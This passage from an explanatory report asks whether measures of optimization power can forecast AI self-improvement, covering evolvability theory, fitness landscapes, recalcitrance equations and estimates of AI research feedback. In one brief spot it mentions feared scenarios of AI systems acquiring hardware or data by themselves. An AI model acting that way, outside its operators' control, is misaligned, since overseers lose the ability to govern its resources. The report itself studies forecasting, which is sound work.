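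Like Yudkowsky's score, this measure ignores how much better one type is than another. It also requires knowing how a type ranks among all possible types, so Peck and Waxman suggest comparing observable traits instead of whole genomes. The RNA experiments discussed earlier come closest to a test on real molecules, but they measured binding strength rather than an organism's fitness.

### What selection can find in polynomial time

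None of these measures shows whether selection can find a particular adaptation within a reasonable time. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant addressed this question by treating evolution as a restricted form of learning. In his theory, an organism responds to its surroundings according to a rule, and it performs better the more often that rule agrees with an ideal one. Mutations produce nearby rules, and selection can compare only their overall performance on a limited number of experiences. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if populations of polynomial size can get close to any rule in the class within a polynomial number of generations.

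Suppose a cell should make a protein only when chemicals A, B and C are all present, and each is present half the time. A cell that always makes the protein is right in 1/8 of cases. One that requires A is right in 5/8 of cases, and one that requires both A and B is right in 7/8. Each step toward the ideal rule makes the cell right more often, and Valiant proved that rules of this kind are evolvable when the inputs are random and independent.

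Now suppose the cell should make the protein when an odd number of chemicals from a certain set are present. A rule that checks for an odd number from any other set is right exactly half the time, even if the sets differ by only one chemical. Mutations that bring the rule's set closer to the right one therefore don't make the rule more accurate until the sets match, and Valiant proved that this class of rules isn't evolvable. With 20 chemicals, there are 1,048,576 possible sets, so finding the right one is like opening the lock with that many settings.

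In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) study how long a population takes to evolve a DNA sequence with a new function. In their model, the population reproduces asexually and mutations arise one at a time. Every sequence close enough to an ideal one has the function, and all other sequences are equally fit.

The expected waiting time grows exponentially with sequence length if a sequence must differ from the ideal one in fewer than three-quarters of its letters to have the function. Otherwise it grows polynomially. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from the ideal one at about three-quarters of its positions. If half the letters already match, for example, the next mutation corrects a wrong letter with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 but spoils a right one with probability 1/2, so it is three times as likely to move the sequence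 away from the ideal as toward it.

About one in 10⁶⁴ random sequences of 1,000 letters matches the ideal sequence in at least half its positions. Bacteria dividing every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years would have had fewer than 10¹⁴ generations. Even 10³⁰ lineages searching in parallel would have tried only about 10⁴⁴ sequences, too few to expect a match. Chatterjee and colleagues add that recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length. This is consistent with MacKay's result, because selection in his model takes polynomial time even without recombination.

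One proposal is that evolution avoids exponential waiting times by repeatedly starting near the target. Gene duplication, for example, can keep producing spare copies of a gene that is only a few mutations away from one with a new function. If a copy of 1,000 letters needs two particular changes, the chance that its next two mutations are the right ones is 2/3,000², or one in 4.5 million. Most copies mutate away from the target and never reach it, but a steady supply of new copies makes success likely. For a fixed number of missing mutations, the number of copies needed grows only polynomially with the length of the gene.

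The exponential result holds only when partial progress brings little or no advantage, so it doesn't apply to functions that selection can improve gradually. Chatterjee and colleagues proposed, but didn't carry out, a laboratory test in which biologists would damage a known gene with a few mutations and count how many separate searches it takes to restore the function.

### Landscapes too hard to climb

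A population may take too long to reach a fitness peak even if every step brings an advantage. Biologists often picture evolution as climbing a fitness landscape, where neighbouring genotypes differ by one mutation and height represents fitness. A local peak is a genotype that no single mutation improves. People commonly assume that a population soon reaches some local peak, even if it isn't the highest.

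Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that this assumption can fail in the NK model when each gene interacts with only two others. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. He also proved that finding a local peak in this model is as hard as any problem in the class PLS, which covers searches for a solution that no small change improves. If some problem in PLS has no polynomial-time algorithm, as most researchers believe, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local peak on every landscape in the model.

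His 2019 paper in *Genetics* extended the argument to landscapes with a single peak. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes how he built one by adding two genes at a time. If a population that always moves to the fittest neighbouring genotype needs k steps to reach the peak, adding two genes this way raises the number to 2(k + 1). Building up from no genes to 100 gives a path of about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. The peak can also be reached in at most 100 uphill steps, but a population that always takes the best available mutation doesn't follow that path.

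These hard landscapes are worst cases. They have fewer interactions than the extreme NK model, in which every position interacts with every other and a population stops improving after about 17 mutations. Their interactions are arranged so that improvements repeatedly make earlier changes worth reversing. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) shows that all uphill paths can be exponentially long even when the interactions form a narrow, chain-like network.

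Other recent work looks for features that make a landscape easy or hard. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter for efficient local search* (2026) proposes, as a first step, measuring the size of the smallest set of genes that includes at least one gene from every interaction. If one central gene interacts with all the others and they don't interact among themselves, the number is 1. Once the central gene stops changing, the population can improve each of the others separately.

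Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, study random landscapes instead of specially constructed ones. When each gene interacts with a fixed share of the others, exponentially many genomes have nearly maximal fitness but little in common. Evolutionary paths that stay near a given fitness level disappear as that level approaches the maximum. At a given lower level, such paths probably exist if each gene interacts with a small enough share of the others.

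Kaznatcheev's theory predicts that some populations will keep improving without reaching a peak, even in a constant environment. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, which is consistent with the theory. But a very large landscape with many small improvements could produce the same pattern without being computationally hard. Some biologically motivated landscapes also look easier to climb. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* models bacteria evolving drug resistance. In this model, the original strain can reach every peak by uphill steps whenever some mutants are fitter than it is, although it may end at a peak that isn't the highest. To test Kaznatcheev's theory directly, biologists would have to measure how genes interact in a real population and show that those interactions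 make every available path to a peak too long.

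## Whether these measures can predict the speed of machine self-improvement

An AI system that is good at AI research can help to build a better system, which can then do better research. This loop could make progress faster and faster, or it could die out because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Bostrom's equation for the rate at which intelligence grows is

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) and R is recalcitrance.

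In a simple case Benthall considers, the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, and outsiders such as a team of researchers contribute a fixed amount, so O = αI + β. If recalcitrance is a constant k, intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate that approaches α/k. A larger team raises β, which speeds up progress but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for a more recent model, in which higher research productivity can speed up progress without making the feedback self-amplifying. Rapid progress alone is therefore weak evidence of an explosion.

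Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence too:

dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ).

As I grows, the right-hand side approaches α/γ. If α is 10 and γ is 2, the system eventually gains about 5 points a year, whether it has a thousand points or a million. The system still puts more and more effort into improving itself, but its intelligence grows only linearly.

### Making the equation testable

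Suppose 100 researchers raise a system's score by 2 points in one year, and 300 researchers raise it by 3 points the next. Recalcitrance (R) was 50 researcher-years per point in the first year and 100 in the second. Any other numbers would also have given some value for R, which is why critics called the equation empty. To predict the third year's growth, we need a rule for how R changes, derived from something other than the growth we want to predict. The third year's results could then disprove a rule such as "recalcitrance doubles every year".

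The choice of units also affects whether growth looks exponential or linear. If a quantity doubles every year, its base-two logarithm rises by 1 every year. Bits are logarithms, so a system that searches blindly and doubles its number of tests every year gains only about 1 bit a year. Growth that becomes infinite in a finite time is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because its logarithm becomes infinite at the same time. Only a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, would hide it.

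Economists have a version of Bostrom's equation with measurable terms. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of a technology, E is research effort and θ is a constant. For AI, A doubles when a new method halves the computing needed to train an equally capable system. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when effort increases, and β determines how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Researchers can estimate both from past data.

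Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling A doubles the amount they do. E is then proportional to A, and dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). If λ is greater than β, efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time. If they are equal, it grows exponentially, and if λ is smaller, it grows more slowly than that. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly asks whether positive feedback outweighs diminishing returns. It also argues that soon after AI systems can automate AI research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

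However, more researchers may not help if they have to wait for each other's results. Epoch AI points out that conventional growth models leave out limits on how much research effort people can use at once. If an experiment takes a month and the next one depends on its result, a million automated researchers can't finish both in a day.

### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), published a year before Bostrom's equation, tried to frame the same question in terms of investment. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could then build an even smarter one. For Yudkowsky, the central issue was the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to get more computing power or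 better algorithms.

Yudkowsky debated this with Hanson in 2008, and both sides drew on evidence such as human evolution, the growth of computing power and the history of chess programs. In the 2013 report he proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves and state which curves it thinks history has ruled out. This is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, because a curve can be wrong, but it is a plan for research and doesn't supply the curve.

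Yudkowsky's example of the growth of hominid brains shows how hard it is to read a curve from history. One might compare the brain sizes of humans and their ancestors to estimate how much intelligence an increase in brain size produces. Yudkowsky thinks this is a mistake. A larger brain uses more energy, so selection enlarges it only while the benefit exceeds the cost. If the wiring had stayed the same, we would expect each additional gram to be worth less than the one before, and growth to stop. Brains kept growing, which he takes as evidence that better wiring was making each additional gram more valuable. Some of the gain in intelligence then came from the wiring, so the comparison would exaggerate what size alone can do. (A richer diet might also have made large brains cheaper, and brain sizes can't separate these explanations.)

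### Benthall's argument from prediction

Benthall tries to estimate recalcitrance for one task, prediction, because a system needs predictions for almost any goal. He models the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with prior probabilities and updates them on data. It can become better at prediction in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
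- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without using data.
- It can collect better data, but for this it has to interact with the world, so the cost depends on its surroundings.

He concludes that a system can't cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

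But an ultimate limit matters only to a system near it. A program that runs at 1 percent of the speed its hardware allows could become 100 times faster before recalcitrance became infinite. Benthall doesn't estimate how far real systems are from their limits. He also assumes that a system can't acquire hardware or data by itself, which excludes much of what people fear. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has real limits, but concludes that in practice they hardly constrain how capable AI could become.

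One commenter called the subtitle, *Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument*, hyperbole, because Benthall himself writes that his argument isn't decisive. The commenter's more lasting point is that if some improvements are much easier to find than others, a system will probably find the easy ones first, and recalcitrance will rise.

### A toy model with search costs

The following model, made for this report, shows how search costs can affect growth. Let C be a system's computing power, measured by the number of steps it can spend on a search. Let b be the number of bits of optimization it can reach when it looks for ways to get more computing power. Suppose that

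dC/dt = gCb,

so each bit adds the same amount, g, to the growth rate of C.

If the system can only guess blindly, reaching b bits takes about 2ᵇ steps, so b = log₂ C. Substituting this into the equation gives db/dt = gb/ln 2, so the number of bits grows exponentially and is finite at every date.

If the system has a method that reaches b bits in bᵏ steps, then b = C^(1/k). This gives db/dt = (g/k)b², whose solution is

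b(t) = b₀ / (1 − gb₀t/k),

where b₀ is the number of bits at the start. It becomes infinite at t = k/(gb₀).

For a fair comparison, let both systems start with C = 65,536 and let k be 4. Each can then reach 16 bits, because 65,536 is both 2¹⁶ and 16⁴. Let g be 0.01 per year, so computing power initially grows at 16 percent a year.

| Years | Bits, exponential search cost | Bits, polynomial search cost |
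|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 12.5 | 19.2 | 32 |
| 20 | 21.4 | 80 |
| 24 | 22.6 | 400 |
| 25 | 22.9 | Infinite |

The last entry means only that the model must fail before year 25, since no real quantity becomes infinite. The system with the exponential cost still becomes fast in the long run, because its growth rate doubles every 48 years.

The result depends as much on how far each bit raises the growth rate as on how much computation the bit requires. If the growth rate still starts at 16 percent but rises with the square of b instead of b itself, the blind guesser also reaches infinity, after about 69 years. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of b, even the system that needs only polynomial computation never reaches infinity. Yudkowsky's score can't be used to determine how far a bit raises the growth rate, because it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than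 another.

The model also assumes that improvements don't run out. We can add recalcitrance by dividing the growth rate by C^δ, where a larger δ means improvements become harder to find more quickly. With the polynomial cost, growth becomes infinite in finite time only if δ is less than 1/k, which is 1/4 in this example. This is the same kind of condition as λ > β in Jones's law. With the exponential cost, any positive δ eventually makes growth slower than exponential.

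Finally, in the model, the system reinvests its gains instantly. If every improvement instead requires building a chip or training a new AI model, and this always takes at least a month, then only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period. If each improvement is finite, the total improvement over that period is finite too.

### Does NP-hardness rule out an explosion?

*What is optimization power, formally?* suggests that people may expect explosive growth because they treat the optimizer as a black box. The post argues that imagining such a box turning itself into a "superoptimizer" is easy but ignores what is known about computational complexity.

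Designing a better AI system involves optimization problems, and many optimization problems are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, the argument goes, a system that doubles its computing power can handle only slightly larger problems, as in the toy model with exponential cost. Self-improvement would therefore soon slow down.

Even if we accept the toy model, the argument has a gap, because P ≠ NP rules out polynomial running time but doesn't imply fully exponential running time. Some NP-hard problems on flat maps have algorithms whose running time grows roughly like 2^√n, where n is the size of the map. If reaching b bits takes 2^(4√b) steps, which is again 65,536 steps for 16 bits, the toy model becomes infinite after about 69 years. To exclude this, the argument needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

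The argument also assumes that the system needs the best solution. For the knapsack problem, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a result within 1 percent of the best. This reply doesn't work for every problem. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm for MAX-3SAT can guarantee much more than random guessing achieves.

Most researchers don't need a guarantee for the hardest cases, though. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three units is NP-complete, yet gradient descent routinely finds good settings for networks with billions of adjustable numbers. It doesn't have to find the best settings, and the networks and data that people use are not the ones that make the problem hard. The proof would therefore have been a poor guide to whether large networks would be useful. Some problems are hard in typical cases too, such as finding an input with a given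 hash, but AI research doesn't usually require solving them.

A designer can also change the problem. If one type of network is hard to train, the designer can try another that does the same job, and a hardness result for the original network no longer applies. But searching for a better formulation also takes work, and complexity theory doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

Small gains in a score can also matter a lot, as the essay on Gwern Branwen's website argued. If a player improves from winning 50 percent of games against an equal opponent to winning 55 percent, the player's chance of winning a 101-game match rises from 50 to about 84 percent. In the toy model, this reply concerns the benefit of a bit, not the computation needed to gain it.

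NP-hardness is a good reason to doubt that any system could solve every design problem efficiently. But it doesn't determine the returns on the problems AI researchers face, so those returns have to be measured.

### Older measurements of returns

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in these fields, but steady gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power.

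This looks like the exponential growth in computing that the toy model requires, but the resemblance depends on how performance is measured. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If every doubling of computing power adds 50 points, it multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 1.33. The odds therefore rise as a power of the computing used, while the rating rises only with its logarithm.

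Better algorithms can do the same work with fewer steps. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) collected the history of 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved so much that they transformed what people could use them for. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 percent of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. Improvement varies so much that an average over all algorithms is a poor guide to any one of them, including those used to train AI.

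CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an early example from language models that write computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 percent. Forecasts at the time, which assumed that methods would stay the same, suggested that $1 billion would raise this share only to about 80 percent, and $1 trillion to 90 percent. But record pass rates had already exceeded these figures because users had found more inventive ways to apply the existing models.

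### How fast AI algorithms improve

To separate better methods from bigger budgets, researchers need a scale of capability that covers many years. This is difficult because AI systems soon get nearly full marks on most tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model m a capability C_m and each test b a difficulty D_b, and fitted the formula

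score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α_b is the steepness of the test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The capability estimates were 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The most capable models had improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Within a family of models trained by the same method, capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. With compute held fixed, better methods added about 0.297 units a year. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, reaching a given capability took about a sixth as much training compute each year as the year before.

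The figure of 6 is very uncertain. The researchers had suitable data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that past improvements saved much more at large scales than at small ones. If so, algorithms might improve less once developers stop building larger computers.

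Ho and colleagues also converted their capability units into time horizons. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. One more unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. Ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, which makes the time horizon about four times as long. The same progress is a small linear gain on one scale and a power law on the other, so we can't tell from either scale alone whether returns are diminishing in the sense that matters for self-improvement.

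The researchers tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. In the real data, progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method can't identify the cause of an acceleration, so this isn't necessarily a sign that AI was speeding up AI research.

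### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to estimate the feedback itself. They distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even though the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. Acceleration need not lead to an explosion. In the toy model with exponential cost, for example, the growth rate keeps rising but computing power is always finite.

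Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities along this loop gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

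The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. The condition then holds if one more point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

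They estimate the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

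Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation rough and think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated. Productive engineers also add less to total research than the figure suggests, because research needs experiments as well as labour. But the return per point is probably rising, which an average can hide. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the return per point over those 8 would have been about 17 percent, which is above the threshold.

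The threshold also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The next table, calculated for this report, varies only that rate. The paper cites estimates of 2.5, 3 and 10 for different scales or parts of the training process, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate was 6.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
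| 3 times | 15% |
| 6 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With a factor of 6, the threshold nearly equals the estimated return, and with a factor of 10 it falls below it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the assumption that research inputs tripled may already be out of date. The paper's numbers reasonably support the finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but they are too uncertain to establish it.

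Even if AI progress crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient nearly halves the total computing needed, but improving it further saves little more. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt. Acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and have less effect on the wider economy.

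*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organizations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organization's research is. An estimate based on one company could therefore miss feedback that passes through its competitors.

### What agents achieve per dollar

A more direct approach is to give AI agents a research problem and measure how much they spend. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, proposed a measure of optimization ability called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better investment only below that budget. Unlike Yudkowsky's score, this measure includes the cost of labour, computing and experiments.

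METR measured agents' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors estimated that each 1 percent improvement took them about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. METR then ran several agents with budgets of more than $10,000, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. Their horizons were between zero and $3,000, which corresponds to a speedup of at most about 1.2 percent. Experiments accounted for most of the cost. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, then levelled off.

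*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly collects all the apples it can reach, so sending it back gains little. A person with a ladder can still pick the higher ones at the usual rate. On this account, recalcitrance depends on who is searching and what similar searchers have already found, as well as on the system that researchers want to improve. Bostrom's equation suggests instead that recalcitrance is a single property of that system.

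The results may not apply to the latest models. The Decoder noted that METR hadn't tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which all came out later. The agents also worked alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. METR expects its measure to stop working eventually, because if an agent's returns never fall below a human's, there is no budget at which they are equal.

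### Translating the results into bits

These studies measure test scores, task lengths, training compute and money. To convert any of these measurements into bits of optimization, we would need a baseline and the probability that the baseline does at least as well.

Measuring optimization power from test scores requires knowing how success on one question is related to success on another. Suppose a baseline model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a new model gets 90 right. If the questions are independent, this result scores about 56 bits. If they come in ten groups of ten, and a model that can answer one question in a group can answer them all, getting nine groups right scores only 6.5 bits. Published averages usually don't show which case is closer to the truth.

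A time horizon has a different problem because it measures how long a task takes people, not how rare success is. An eight-hour task might consist of eight steps that the baseline gets right 99 percent of the time each, for a total of about 0.1 bits, or eight steps that it gets right half the time each, for a total of 8 bits. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* also questions whether difficulties as different as those of routine work and discovering the laws of electromagnetism can be measured in one unit of time.

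A sixfold reduction in training compute is 2.6 doublings, but it isn't 2.6 bits of optimization. It would be if developers found good models by random guessing and used the freed compute to make six times as many guesses. But they use gradient descent, which is far more efficient than guessing.

The speedrun is the easiest of these cases to convert. Researchers could have an older agent propose 1,000 changes to the program and time each one repeatedly to reduce noise. If one made training at least 1 percent faster, a 1 percent improvement would score about 10 bits against that agent. Scoring larger improvements would take far more proposals, because a 20-bit outcome turns up about once in a million proposals.

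Even then, a forecaster would have to know how much each additional bit speeds up the next round of research, which is the factor g in the toy model. Cunningham and colleagues need a similar number, the gain in research effort per point of their index, and write that they have almost no evidence for it. They suggest a randomized trial that gives researchers AI systems of different capability and compares how much the researchers achieve.
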